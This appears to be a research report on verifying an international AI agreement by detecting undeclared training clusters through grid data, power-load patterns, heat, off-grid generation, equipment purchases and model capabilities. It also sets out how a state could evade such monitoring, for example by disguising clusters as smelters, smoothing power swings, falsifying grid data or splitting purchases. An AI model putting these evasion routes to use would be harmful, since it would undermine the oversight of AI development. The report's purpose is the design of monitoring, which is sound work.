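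So the buoy would probably have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from its coastal baseline. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would still need to identify the source. A small underwater drone with sonar could image the whole cluster in a few passes, but a watchful state could detect it. An agreement could provide for seabed microphones and regular drone surveys in advance. A state that refused them would attract suspicion, although navies have other reasons to keep foreign microphones away from their submarines.

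Teague and colleagues consider construction the best time to catch an underwater data center. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has stopped broadcasting. Perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pods, and analysts already track shipyard production with satellite images. Tracking ships would not expose a cable that the state laid before monitoring began or passed off as part of a wind farm. But if the pods needed frequent repairs, ships would have to keep returning to the same spot.

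### Ordinary industrial buildings

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building than an underwater site. Technicians can reach the servers in both. An industrial building also receives equipment in normal shipments, and people going to work there don't attract attention. Both kinds of site may be easier to find than an underwater one once they are running, but they don't require the shipyards and cable ships that make an underwater project conspicuous. The ranking seems right, although the paper supports it with only a brief comparison and gives no detection estimates for sites on land.

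Heat makes a data center difficult to disguise as an ordinary building. A 150 MW cluster in a 20,000-square-meter building would give off about 7,500 watts per square meter of floor, while an office building needs roughly 100 watts per square meter of cooling. A building that looked like a warehouse from the ground would therefore have far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cooling tower would therefore not be suspicious on a building this large unless it was one of the many needed to cool 150 MW.

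Heavy industry is better cover because, like a data center, it uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Wasil and colleagues mention power plants, which may already release many times as much heat as a hidden cluster would. Inspectors would then have to check whether the plant's fuel use matched the electricity it delivered.

Inspectors can also check whether a supposed factory is making anything. An aluminum smelter drawing 150 MW produces around 250 tonnes of metal a day, or about 23,000 tonnes over the 90 days of the reference run, and takes in about 500 tonnes of refined ore a day. If a site has the power lines and cooling of a smelter but few trucks or trains carry ore in and metal out, inspectors have good reason to ask for a visit. A state could run a smaller real smelter beside the servers to produce some of that traffic, so inspectors would need to compare the amount of metal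 with the amount of power. An inspector inside the building can easily tell a smelter from a data center, and Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to be most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

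## Electricity use and grid data as evidence

If the reference cluster draws 130 MW all year, it uses about 1.1 terawatt-hours (TWh). The United States uses roughly 4,000 TWh a year and China more than 10,000, so the cluster would add about 0.03 percent to the American total or 0.01 percent to the Chinese one. The 90-day run uses 0.28 TWh.

No country measures its electricity consumption precisely enough to reveal a single undeclared cluster. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites a study that puts the uncertainty in Great Britain's annual distribution losses at 0.15 to 0.3 percent of the electricity delivered. In the United States, the same percentage would be 6 to 12 TWh, as much as five to ten reference clusters use in a year.

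The cluster is much easier to detect closer to the site. Power plants send electricity over high-voltage lines to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Feeder lines then carry the electricity to customers.

| Level of the grid | Typical load | Reference cluster (130 MW) | One 1 MW site | 16 H100s with cooling (26 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the United States | About 460 GW on average | 0.03% | 0.0002% | Negligible |
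| High-voltage line | Tens of MW to 1 GW or more | 13% of a 1 GW line | 0.1% of a 1 GW line | At most about 0.1% |
| Distribution substation | 10 to 100 MW | More than the whole substation | 1 to 10% | 0.03 to 0.3% |
| Feeder line | 6.5 MW at its peak | 20 feeders | 15% | 0.4% |

The reference cluster is too large for an ordinary distribution substation, so it would need its own connection to the high-voltage network. A meter accurate to 0.5 percent on a 1 GW substation is off by at most 5 MW, so 130 MW of unexplained load would be obvious to anyone who read the meter. A 1 MW site stands out only on its own feeder, and even there a hospital or cold-storage warehouse could draw as much.

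### What each source of grid data can resolve

| Data | Who holds it | How often | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meters | Utility | Every 15 to 60 minutes, or monthly | Average load and how steady it is | Fast changes, and what lies behind the meter |
| Feeder and substation meters | Utility or grid operator | Every few seconds | A large load switching on | Often, which customer caused it |
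| Connection requests | Utility or grid operator | Once, before construction | Planned size, place and date | Whether the stated use is true |
| Generation statistics | Power companies and governments | Monthly | Each plant's output | Where the electricity went |
| Satellite images of lines and transformers | Anyone who buys them | Days to weeks | How much power a site could take | How much it does take |
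| Power-quality sensors | Grid operators and researchers | Up to 120 times a second | Rapid swings and their rhythm | Loads with the swings smoothed out |

A modern billing meter samples the current thousands of times a second but normally saves only the total energy used in each interval. These totals are enough to reveal a load that never switches off. About 85 percent of American commercial meters can collect such data, though Parshall notes that reading them raises legal and privacy concerns in some places.

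Grid connection requests give the earliest warning. A developer who wants 130 MW from a public grid usually has to apply well before construction ends, so that engineers can check whether the lines can carry it. But developers abandon many projects after applying, and a state could file its request under a factory's name. Inspectors would learn most by comparing the stated purpose with the building that later appears.

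The size and number of transformers visible in a satellite image give a rough upper limit on a site's power, though the actual load may be far lower. Thermal images can help show which transformers are working, and orders can show who bought them.

### The load shape of AI training

A large training run uses a lot of power day and night, and its power use can rise and fall rapidly as thousands of chips work in step. Both patterns are useful to an inspector.

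The usual measure of how steadily a building uses power is the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A business that closes at night has a load factor of around 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock should be close to 1. Parshall examined 796 buildings, mostly on campuses, that used at least 50 kW on average. Only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. The same share of the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings of that size would be about 3,700, but a government simulation of the whole building stock gives only eight. The simulation probably understates how steadily buildings use power, so the real number of false alarms, or ordinary buildings mistaken for clusters, is uncertain.

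The swings come from the dip in power while the chips exchange results, as Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the size of the swing:

(700 W at full power − 100 W idle) ÷ 0.9 power-supply efficiency ≈ 667 W per chip

With 100,000 H100s, power draw rises and falls by 66.7 MW, about half the reference cluster's load, every second to every few tens of seconds.

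This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every chip drops to idle at once. Parshall analyzed a logged job on 16 H100s in which power pulsed about every ten seconds, but the swing was only 9 percent of the group's total load, including cooling. The same percentage of the reference cluster's load would be about 12 MW. Large clusters may well swing more than small ones, so the true figure could be anywhere between 12 MW and the near-worst case.

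Grid operators have already recorded such swings without looking for secret training. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the Virginia utility Dominion found an oscillation of about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, in a year of synchrophasor data. Synchrophasors are sensors that time-stamp their measurements so that engineers can compare distant parts of the grid. Engineers first mistook the oscillation for a stability problem, but it came from data-center workloads.

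When one job runs in sync across several campuses, the same load pattern appears at each substation, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). A grid operator could therefore link sites that seem unrelated. This would work less well against DiLoCo and similar methods, because each site trains at its own pace between exchanges. The pauses for those exchanges might coincide, but Parshall points out that nobody has recorded them in power data.

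The swings are also disappearing from legitimate data centers, because they can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips. Meta's software gives the chips dummy calculations during the pauses. On a cluster that filled the region's data centers, it removed the swings completely and slowed the work by less than 3 percent. *EasyRider* (2026) describes hardware in the rack that turns a sudden 80 percent drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Nvidia has built power smoothing into the GB200.

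Regulation will probably speed up the smoothing of power demand at large AI sites. In March 2026 the North American grid's reliability organization moved to draft standards for these sites, partly because their demand is volatile (Behr, 2026, *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*). A strong, regular pulse in a supposed factory's power demand would be good evidence of synchronized computing, but a flat load is weak evidence either way, since a compliant data center and a hidden one could both produce it.

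### Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines

Any large load that runs around the clock can look like the reference cluster on a monthly electricity bill. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites average 150 MW or more. They are refineries, chemical works, steel mills, smelters and chip factories. Governments and trade analysts document these industries well, so checking every site would be manageable.

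Smelters and chip factories have steady loads, but inspectors can check their deliveries and output. Steel mills with electric furnaces also have large load swings, but these follow the melting of scrap and are much less regular than the swings from training steps. Data centers also react differently to grid faults. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, explains that many of them can drop off the grid at once after a fault because electronics control their power supply. A slide deck from the engineering association CIGRE, *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025), lists cases in which faults knocked out data-center sites of 68 and 80 MW. A site's reaction to a fault, such as one caused by lightning, might therefore reveal that a supposed factory is a data center.

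Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI clusters because they are also warehouses full of chips that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, with some as large as 500 MW.

Unlike chips training an AI model, mining chips work independently, so their power use does not fluctuate in step. Miners also often switch off when electricity is expensive, whereas stopping a training run leaves billions of dollars of hardware idle. A Bitcoin miner can also prove what it has been doing, because the currency's public ledger records every payment. If Bitcoin mining worldwide uses around 18 GW, a 130 MW mine of average efficiency should earn about 0.7 percent of all new bitcoins. An operator who could not show roughly that income would need to explain the shortfall.

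### Small sites behind a larger customer's meter

A state could also connect hidden chips behind the meter of a business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that this goes unnoticed only if the chips increase the host's load by less than a fifth. At that ratio, the whole reference cluster would need a host that draws at least 650 MW. Some aluminum smelters in China and the Persian Gulf are that large, as are the biggest declared data centers, but very few other sites are.

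Small groups of chips can be hidden in far more places. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could host 16 H100s each. A covert run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 130 of these sites. Inspectors who knew the group size would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by visiting about 2,650 random sites a year. Over two years they would visit 2.3 percent of the possible hosts, and the chance that they missed all 130 would be 0.977¹³⁰, or about 5 percent. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

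These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on the generous assumptions that every visit to a guilty site succeeds and that inspectors spot every group that adds more than a fifth to its host's load. A simple test using monthly energy missed 17 to 26 percent of such groups. If inspectors relied on that test and half their visits failed, they would need about four times as many visits, or more than 10,000 a year.

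Continuous monitoring for training pulses would currently produce too many false alarms. If each of America's 200,000 feeders produced one false alarm a day, inspectors would receive 6 million a month.

### How authorities find illegal cryptocurrency mines

Governments have spent years looking for illegal cryptocurrency mines through their electricity use, which is the closest thing to a field test of finding undeclared data centers the same way. Parshall collected cases from official statements and press reports.

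Malaysia's national utility watches for sudden increases in demand, checks for tampered meters and has tried out meters on local transformers. Between 2020 and 2025, it uncovered 14,489 premises where cryptocurrency miners were stealing power. In Chelan County, Washington, the utility had identified 28 unauthorized mines by March 2018 and shut down 19. In Russia's Irkutsk region, where officials look for growing consumption and changed load profiles, the electricity retailer estimated in August 2025 that the region had more than 8,000 suspected illegal mining points.

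Iran gives some idea of how much a state can miss. The head of its grid company said authorities had seized 240,000 machines in three years, which had used about 800 MW. A deputy estimated that another 700,000 were still running, using about 2,000 MW. If that is right, the authorities had found about a quarter of the machines, and the rest were using as much power as fifteen reference clusters. But the machines were scattered among many owners, which made them harder to find than one large site.

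China's experience is similar. In June 2021, Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 mining projects that the state grid company had identified. Mining-pool data showed almost no Bitcoin mining in China that August, then 22.3 percent of the world total in September, which Cambridge researchers took as a sign of underground mining. In Jiangsu province, investigators found 4,502 mining addresses, but they did so through internet traffic to mining pools, which a hidden training cluster would have no reason to contact.

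British Columbia had more success with a different illegal load. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. This is an average of 97 MW, close to the draw of the reference cluster, but spread over perhaps 4,000 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later used about 9,000 measuring points to compare the power entering each feeder with the power its customers paid for. BC Hydro says theft fell by more than 80 percent, although most of the early reduction came before the feeder comparison was working.

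False alarms are common, and few of these authorities publish a rate for mining alone. In 2024 the Spanish utility Endesa found about 71,000 frauds of all kinds in 428,000 inspections, so five out of six inspections found none. CenterPoint, in Texas, confirms theft in 50 to 60 percent of its field visits. Parshall's simple monthly test wrongly flagged 17 of 804 ordinary meters that supplied no chips. At that rate, applying the test to the 1.2 million American accounts that average at least 26 kW would send inspectors to about 26,000 innocent customers.

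In most of these searches, the utility also had its own reason to look, because it was losing money to miners and growers who stole electricity or paid the wrong tariff. An AI inspectorate would lack this advantage. Comparing the electricity supplied with the electricity billed reveals only unbilled power. A hidden cluster that pays its bills raises both amounts equally, so the comparison would miss it.

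### Gas turbines, reactors and other off-grid supply

A site that generates its own electricity leaves no trace in a utility's billing data. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to hide a site of any size, and say it may look more normal as legitimate data centers install their own generators. That seems right for a 1 MW site, which could run on generators like those at a hospital, but the fuel and equipment for a 150 MW site are much harder to hide.

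| Supply | Capacity | What 150 MW would take | Visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile gas turbines | Up to about 35 MW each | At least five, plus spares | Gas pipeline, hot exhaust, nitrogen oxides |
| A factory's own power plant | Often hundreds of MW | Part of one plant's output | Fuel use that exceeds what production and power exports explain |
| Small civilian reactors | 35 to 125 MW each in recent Russian and Chinese designs | Two to five | Years of construction, cooling water, nuclear fuel |
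| Naval reactors | Tens to low hundreds of MW | One to several | A ship or submarine kept in port, and heavy cables to shore |
| Batteries | They store power but do not produce it | 3.6 gigawatt-hours per day | About 900 large containers for one day's supply |

A gas turbine turns roughly 37 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 150 MW takes about 400 MW of gas, or nearly a million cubic meters a day. The rest of the energy leaves as hot exhaust, so a cluster running on gas gives off more than twice as much heat as the chips alone. Diesel would avoid the need for a gas pipeline but would require around thirty tanker trucks every day.

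An existing factory power plant is probably the best cover for an undeclared data center. About half of the fifty large American sites generate their own power. Parshall notes that such a site would have to cut either its production or its electricity sales to power the chips, and in the United States either cut would show up in meter readings or official statistics. In a state that falsifies those statistics, inspectors would have to check the plant's fuel deliveries instead.

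A state without nuclear weapons would have to declare a civilian reactor to the IAEA under its safeguards agreement. Naval reactors are a more serious gap, because navies guard them closely and inspectors rarely have a right to approach them. Scher and Thiergart count at least 100 of these reactors in the US fleet. However, much of a warship's steam normally drives its propellers, so using all of it for electricity could require a conversion. The navy also couldn't send a ship to sea while it powered a data center.

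Batteries can hide the rapid swings in power use or run a site for a few hours, but the 90-day run would need 324 gigawatt-hours, or about 81,000 battery containers. Batteries are therefore useful to a hidden cluster only alongside another power source.

### Rising efficiency and the shrinking signal

As chips become more efficient, the power that the reference cluster needs falls each year:

future power = 130 MW ÷ (yearly improvement)ʸᵉᵃʳˢ

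Pilz and colleagues found a yearly factor of 1.34, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 1.43. Scher and Thiergart cite a faster rate of about 1.6 for chips.

| Improvement per year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 67 MW | 43 MW |
| 1.34 | 54 MW | 30 MW |
| 1.43 | 44 MW | 22 MW |
| 1.6 | 32 MW | 12 MW |

At the middle rate, the cluster would still need power from several feeders in five years. At the fastest rate, it would be only slightly larger than the 10 MW sites that automated satellite searches can recognize.

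Newer chips have already reduced the power needed for a given amount of training. Ardestani and colleagues found that a site of about 150 MW filled with GB200s does 1.9 times as much training work as one filled with H100s. At that ratio, the reference cluster would need about 68 MW instead of 130 MW. To benefit, however, a state has to obtain the newest chips, which are the ones that factory records and export controls cover best.

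The signal shrinks much faster if the agreement is meant to stop a particular capability instead of a fixed amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. Combined with the 1.34 rate, this would reduce 130 MW to about 2 MW in three years. If an agreement slowed research on algorithms and the yearly gain fell to a factor of 1.5, the result would be 16 MW. Either way, inspectors who never lowered their power threshold would soon be searching for sites far larger than a cheating state needed.

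### When the suspected state owns the grid data

Nearly all the methods above assume that the meter readings are honest. Parshall restricts his conclusion to domestic monitoring with trusted measurements, conditions that fit a government looking for a rogue company. An international inspectorate may be dealing with a government that owns the utility and could have ordered the cluster built.

A state that falsifies its grid data could delete a data center's account and record its electricity as line losses. If a grid carries 4,000 TWh a year and loses 5 percent, the losses are 200 TWh, about the yearly use of 175 reference clusters. The falsification is harder to hide in the figures for a single substation, where losses should be small and predictable, but outsiders seldom see those figures.

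Wasil and colleagues suggest that foreign governments could obtain grid data through espionage or measure activity on the grid with their own devices. They compare this to how economists used energy data to question China's growth figures. Outsiders can catch a national exaggeration this way, but an error of 0.01 percent is far too small to detect.

Outsiders may get better evidence from their own sensors. Nvidia notes that swings in power use during AI training can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the grid. A sensor in an ordinary wall socket near the site, or perhaps in an embassy, could in principle detect these changes without the utility's help. Slow swings between 0.1 and 1 hertz may also excite natural oscillations in a large grid, which sensors far from the source could detect. Nobody seems to have published a case of locating an unknown data center this way, and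 power smoothing would remove much of the signal.

With the state's consent, inspectors could install their own sealed meters at substations and check that the power going in matches the loads coming out. The meters would be accurate enough. On the Caltech campus, Parshall found that readings from two ordinary meters on either side of a transformer differed by only about 0.02 percent of the load after he corrected for constant errors and losses. Monitoring large sites would take modest work because the United States has only about fifty industrial sites that average 150 MW or more. Inspectors would need data from more than 900,000 buildings to cover every commercial building that uses as much power as 16 H100s.

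## Purchases of cooling, power and network equipment as evidence

A state that falsifies its electricity data still has to buy transformers to bring in the power, cooling equipment, and network equipment to link the chips. If any of these come from abroad, a foreign manufacturer, bank or customs office will have a record of the sale that the state can't alter.

### A bill of materials for the reference cluster

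The quantities below are for 100,000 H100s whose computing equipment draws 150 MW, plus 10 percent for cooling and electrical losses. They are rough estimates scaled up from published designs. The count of cooling equipment can vary tenfold depending on the design.

| Item | Purpose | Approximate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Take power from a high-voltage line | 4, including a spare |
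| Small transformers | Lower the voltage again near the servers | 60 to 70 |
| Switchgear | Distributes power and cuts it off in a fault | 60 to 70 switchboards, plus medium-voltage cabinets |
| Backup generators | Supply power during a grid failure | 55 to 65, or none |
| Chillers | Cool the building's water | 8 to 10 large ones or about 90 small ones |
| Coolant distribution units | Pump liquid through the servers | Up to 150 large ones or 1,560 small ones |
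| Optical transceivers | Connect equipment to fiber cables | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Network switches | Direct data between chips | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to each chip | 8 million gigabytes |

*Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes how a large site divides its power supply. An 80 megavolt-ampere transformer delivers about 76 MW, so three can carry the site's load. Closer to the servers, developers use rows of identical 2.5 or 3 megavolt-ampere transformers, each with its own switchboard and generator.

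The largest water-cooled chillers remove 15 to 20 MW of heat each, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Air-cooled chillers are much smaller. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 of them at xAI's Colossus 2, with a combined capacity of about 200 MW. Coolant distribution units typically handle more than 1 MW, but Lockwood, a supercomputer specialist, describes small ones at the original Colossus, one per rack of 64 chips.

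An optical transceiver is a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) counts 98,304 transceivers between the chips and the first layer of switches. That layer makes up 25 to 33 percent of the network's links, so the whole network has roughly 300,000 to 400,000 links and needs at least as many transceivers. NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists 48 switches in the main network of a 127-server cluster, which scales up to about 4,700 for 100,000 chips. The actual number could be higher, because a larger network needs more layers, or lower if the operator buys switches with more ports.

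### Why transceivers are better indicators than generators

An item is a good indicator if it has few suppliers, a long lead time, little other use and no easy substitute. The table ranks the items from best to worst. The ranking is a judgment, since nobody has tested it on a real hidden site.

| Item | Suppliers | Other buyers | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Few outside AI and supercomputing | Buy finished chips, which already contain it |
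| High-speed transceivers | Specialist firms such as Innolight and Eoptolink | Other data centers, telephone companies | Copper cables for the shortest links |
| High-speed switches | Nvidia, and firms that use Broadcom's switch chips | Other data centers | A larger number of slower switches |
| Liquid-cooling parts | Specialist cooling firms | Other AI data centers, supercomputers | Air cooling, for H100s but not GB200s |
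| Large transformers | Heavy electrical manufacturers | Utilities, factories, power plants | An existing substation |
| Chillers | Many | Offices, hospitals, factories | Cooling towers or cold seawater |
| Switchgear | Many | Almost any large building | Second-hand equipment |
| Backup generators | Many | Hospitals, factories, mines | Leave them out |

An aluminum smelter that draws 150 MW needs transformers and switchgear, just as a data center does, but it does not need 300,000 high-speed transceivers. The number of transceivers also rises with the number of chips, so inspectors can roughly estimate the size of the cluster from a large unexplained order.

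The type of transceiver can indicate the layout. Patel and Nishball explain that the cheapest modules reach about 50 meters, while those that reach 500 meters to 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much. Modules for longer distances cost over ten times as much. An order for many expensive modules suggests that several buildings are working together.

Transceivers also fail, so an operator needs spares. If each of 100,000 links fails once every five years, as Patel and Nishball assume, about 4,900 will fail during the 90-day run, and some of those will need new parts.

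The main way to avoid this indicator is to use copper cables between the chips and the first switches. This would eliminate the 98,304 transceivers there, but the operator would still need roughly 200,000 to 300,000 for the other layers. Splitting the cluster into small sites would remove more of the upper layers.

Purchases of liquid-cooling parts are good evidence of newer chips. An ordinary cloud-computing rack gives off 15 to 20 kilowatts of heat, while a GB200 rack gives off about 120 and needs liquid piped directly to its chips. Demand from these racks has even caused shortages of the small couplings that let technicians disconnect a hose without spilling. H100s can run on air cooling, so a state that bought no liquid-cooling parts could still have built the reference cluster.

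Diesel generators are weak evidence because many industries use the same 3 MW models, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note. A hidden cluster could also do without them, since an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved copy. Chillers are also easy to replace. Epoch AI found that by February 2026 the operator of Colossus 1 had disconnected or removed all its air-cooled chillers and was relying on cooling towers.

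Large transformers can give the earliest warning, though they have many other uses. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average wait in 2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear. pv magazine (2026) cites analysts who say the largest units can take four years. Manufacturers usually build these transformers for a particular power line, so an order may also help inspectors locate the planned site. However, a buyer with enough money or existing stock can move faster than these averages. Colossus 2 had its 119 chillers less than six months after xAI bought the building.

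### From trade records to an unexplained remainder

Inspectors could turn purchase records into evidence in four steps:

1. Collect customs declarations and public tenders for the listed equipment.
2. Have suppliers report their sales, delivery addresses and any orders they refused.
3. Match each delivery to a declared data center or another known user, and check during inspections that the equipment is there.
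4. Ask the state to explain whatever is left.

The IAEA already does similar work. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes an analyst comparing states' declarations with trade databases. She checks whether the quantities, dates, places and company names agree. The agency can follow up a discrepancy with questions or an inspection.

Some countries release customs records of individual shipments, with a description, price and the names of the parties, while others publish only monthly or yearly totals. Both kinds of record use a standard international system of about 5,000 product codes, which are often too broad to isolate a particular product. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, describes how pressure sensors for uranium enrichment plants share a code with ordinary pressure gauges. The controlled sensors cost around $1,000, so the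 researchers kept only trade with an average price between $800 and $1,200. Inspectors could filter network equipment in the same way, because a high-speed switch costs far more than the home routers that share its code. They would have to update the filter often, though, because prices in this industry change quickly.

Refused orders are useful evidence because a buyer who fails with one supplier will probably try another. Tarvainen (2009), in *Unfair Trade*, explains that the IAEA set up a trade analysis unit in 2004, after the discovery of Libya's secret nuclear program. The agency had noticed weak signs of that program but could not tell whether they were important. By the end of 2007, it had asked roughly 20 states to report refused exports and unfilled inquiries voluntarily.

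A worked example, with invented figures, shows how the matching might expose the reference cluster. Suppose a state receives the following equipment over two years:

| | Transceivers | Liquid-cooling capacity | Large transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 2,000,000 | 900 MW | 60 |
| Found at declared data centers | 1,400,000 | 700 MW | 12 |
| Found at other known users | 150,000 | 20 MW | 44 |
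| Found in warehouses | 100,000 | 30 MW | 0 |
| **Unexplained** | **350,000** | **150 MW** | **4** |

The unexplained transceivers would connect 100,000 chips at 3.5 transceivers per chip, and the unaccounted-for cooling capacity and transformers fit a site of the same size. Any one of these gaps could have an innocent cause, such as a telephone company's poor records, but three gaps of matching size are harder to explain, especially if the deliveries went to the same region.

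As with the chip ledger, the gap should be at least twice the error, so the transceiver count can be off by at most 175,000, or about 9 percent of deliveries. If the state had received 20 million transceivers, the same limit would be less than 1 percent of deliveries.

### Nuclear control lists and the monitoring of Iraq

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary association of exporting states, maintains two control lists. According to the Washington Institute, one covers goods for nuclear use and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. A list for an AI agreement would consist almost entirely of dual-use goods. Members of the group tell one another when they refuse an export, to keep a refused buyer from getting the goods in another country. But as of 2009, they did not regularly share these refusals with the IAEA, according to Tarvainen.

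Export control lists can slow a program down. In 1995 the IAEA reported that Iraq had been unable to buy critical equipment abroad for its nuclear program, notably copper vapor lasers. But inspectors also found foreign equipment in Iraq that export controls had not covered, according to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. The inspectors' decision to publish the suppliers' names was very controversial.

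UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a report by the UN's inspectors, describes Iraq's purchases for its chemical, biological and missile programs. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items for these programs, and about 80 foreign bank branches handled the payments. Western export controls in the 1980s caused shortages and stopped Iraq from buying fermenters for a dedicated biological weapons plant. Iraq responded by using false end-user certificates, turning to suppliers in countries with weaker rules, and buying far more than it immediately needed. Its state oil-refining organization also bought equipment for the chemical weapons program.

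The purchase records nevertheless led to some of the inspectors' most important findings. The inspectors used packaging found in Iraq to trace a supplier of bacterial growth medium, who told them the types and quantities Iraq had bought. They used this information to press Iraq, which reluctantly disclosed parts of its biological weapons program in 1995. Suppliers' records also helped them identify dozens of pieces of undeclared chemical equipment. Iraqi officials did not know which suppliers had talked, so they sometimes named ones the inspectors had never heard of.

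The United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996) reports that the Security Council added a system for monitoring Iraq's imports in March 1996. Exporting governments and Iraq both had to notify inspectors of dual-use shipments, which gave the inspectors two records to compare. Until they left in 1998, the inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports for banned weapons. But they found listed goods that had bypassed the system, which Iraq said it had bought from private traders on the "local market".

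The system deteriorated after the inspectors left. Exporting governments kept sending notifications, but Iraq stopped sending its own and did not resume until late 2002. In the meantime, it imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies. UNMOVIC concludes that export controls and notifications need on-site inspections to back them up.

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal created a similar channel, in which exporters had to seek approval for listed goods. The Institute for Science and International Security counted only 16 proposals in about 17 months, up to mid-June 2017. Inspectors can't tell from that number alone whether Iran needed few listed goods or bought them outside the channel.

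### Screening purchases as banks screen payments

Banks look for customers who split a large sum into small payments to avoid a reporting threshold. Rahman proposed in 2026 that an AI inspectorate look for split purchases of computing equipment in the same way and audit the organizations behind them. Wasil and colleagues had already suggested that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs data. They cite a case in which one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

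The proposal is sound for private companies, and Rahman says it works best for those in market economies. It is weaker against a government, which can order a state-owned bank not to report a payment to a state-owned factory. Rahman acknowledges that no single tool of this kind would defeat a determined state. Foreign suppliers' banks could still report their side of the sale, but they would see little more than the price and the parties' names. Equipment makers know the model, quantity and delivery address, so their reports would probably be more useful.

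Screening buyers also does not reveal where the goods go next. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* finds that checks on a customer's ownership work well before a chip is exported but not for ongoing monitoring. The same limit would apply when an honest distributor resells a transceiver.

Commercial analysts already collect much of the necessary data. SemiAnalysis sells models that cover more than 500 suppliers of data-center equipment, spending on switches and transceivers, and chip deliveries to more than 60 customers. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks over 5,000 sites through permits, property records, power use and satellite images, and its *Energy Model* tracks individual orders for on-site generating equipment.

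An inspectorate could use such models to estimate how much equipment legitimate data centers should be buying. But the models rely heavily on company disclosures, and their estimates can differ widely. SemiAnalysis argues that another firm's estimate of 5 GW under construction in the United States for 2026 is several times too low, because two companies' projects already exceed it. Even a 5 GW difference would equal the capacity of 33 reference clusters.

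### What purchase records can miss

Purchases from **domestic suppliers** leave no customs record. The optical transceiver makers Innolight and Eoptolink are Chinese, so if China were the suspect, its government would control some of the best evidence. If the United States were the suspect, the two companies' sales records could help inspectors, but American firms would hold many of the records of switch sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified government projects have probably obtained their chips through traceable channels. Cooling and power equipment is harder to trace because many more firms make it.

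An agreement that tracks only new orders would miss equipment that a state had already stockpiled. Developers already order power transformers years ahead, and a state that expected an agreement could fill warehouses before it took effect. Inspectors would need several years of past sales records and an initial count of stored equipment. They would also have to monitor equipment after installation, because it can be diverted. Iraq took most of the equipment for producing its biological weapons from facilities that had bought it for legitimate work.

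Splitting purchases among firms to avoid notice is easiest when demand for the equipment is high. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports a forecast that American data centers' spending on electrical equipment will rise from $20 billion to $65 billion a year by 2030. Between January and late April 2026, developers announced $600 billion of very large US data centers, about 170 times the cost of the reference cluster's computing hardware. If 60 firms shared an order for 350,000 transceivers, each would buy fewer than 6,000. That is enough for about 1,700 chips and would be a normal purchase for a small cloud company.

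## What a model reveals about the training behind it

Inspectors can learn about a cluster from its chips, power and equipment, and also from the finished model, because developers generally need more compute to train a more capable model. If a company releases a model much better than its declared training could have produced, inspectors have reason to ask whether the company used more compute than it reported.

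### Estimating compute from ability

When developers increase training compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly regular curve, known as a scaling law. Scores on tests of mathematics or programming also rise, though less regularly. An inspector can therefore find an older model with the same score and a known training run, then adjust for the progress in algorithms since then:

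compute ≈ older model's compute ÷ (yearly improvement)ʸᵉᵃʳˢ

Suppose a company releases a model that matches GPT-6 Astra one year after Astra came out. Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, so the new model should have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the reference cluster's run.

Each input to this estimate could be wrong. The error factors below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this purpose.

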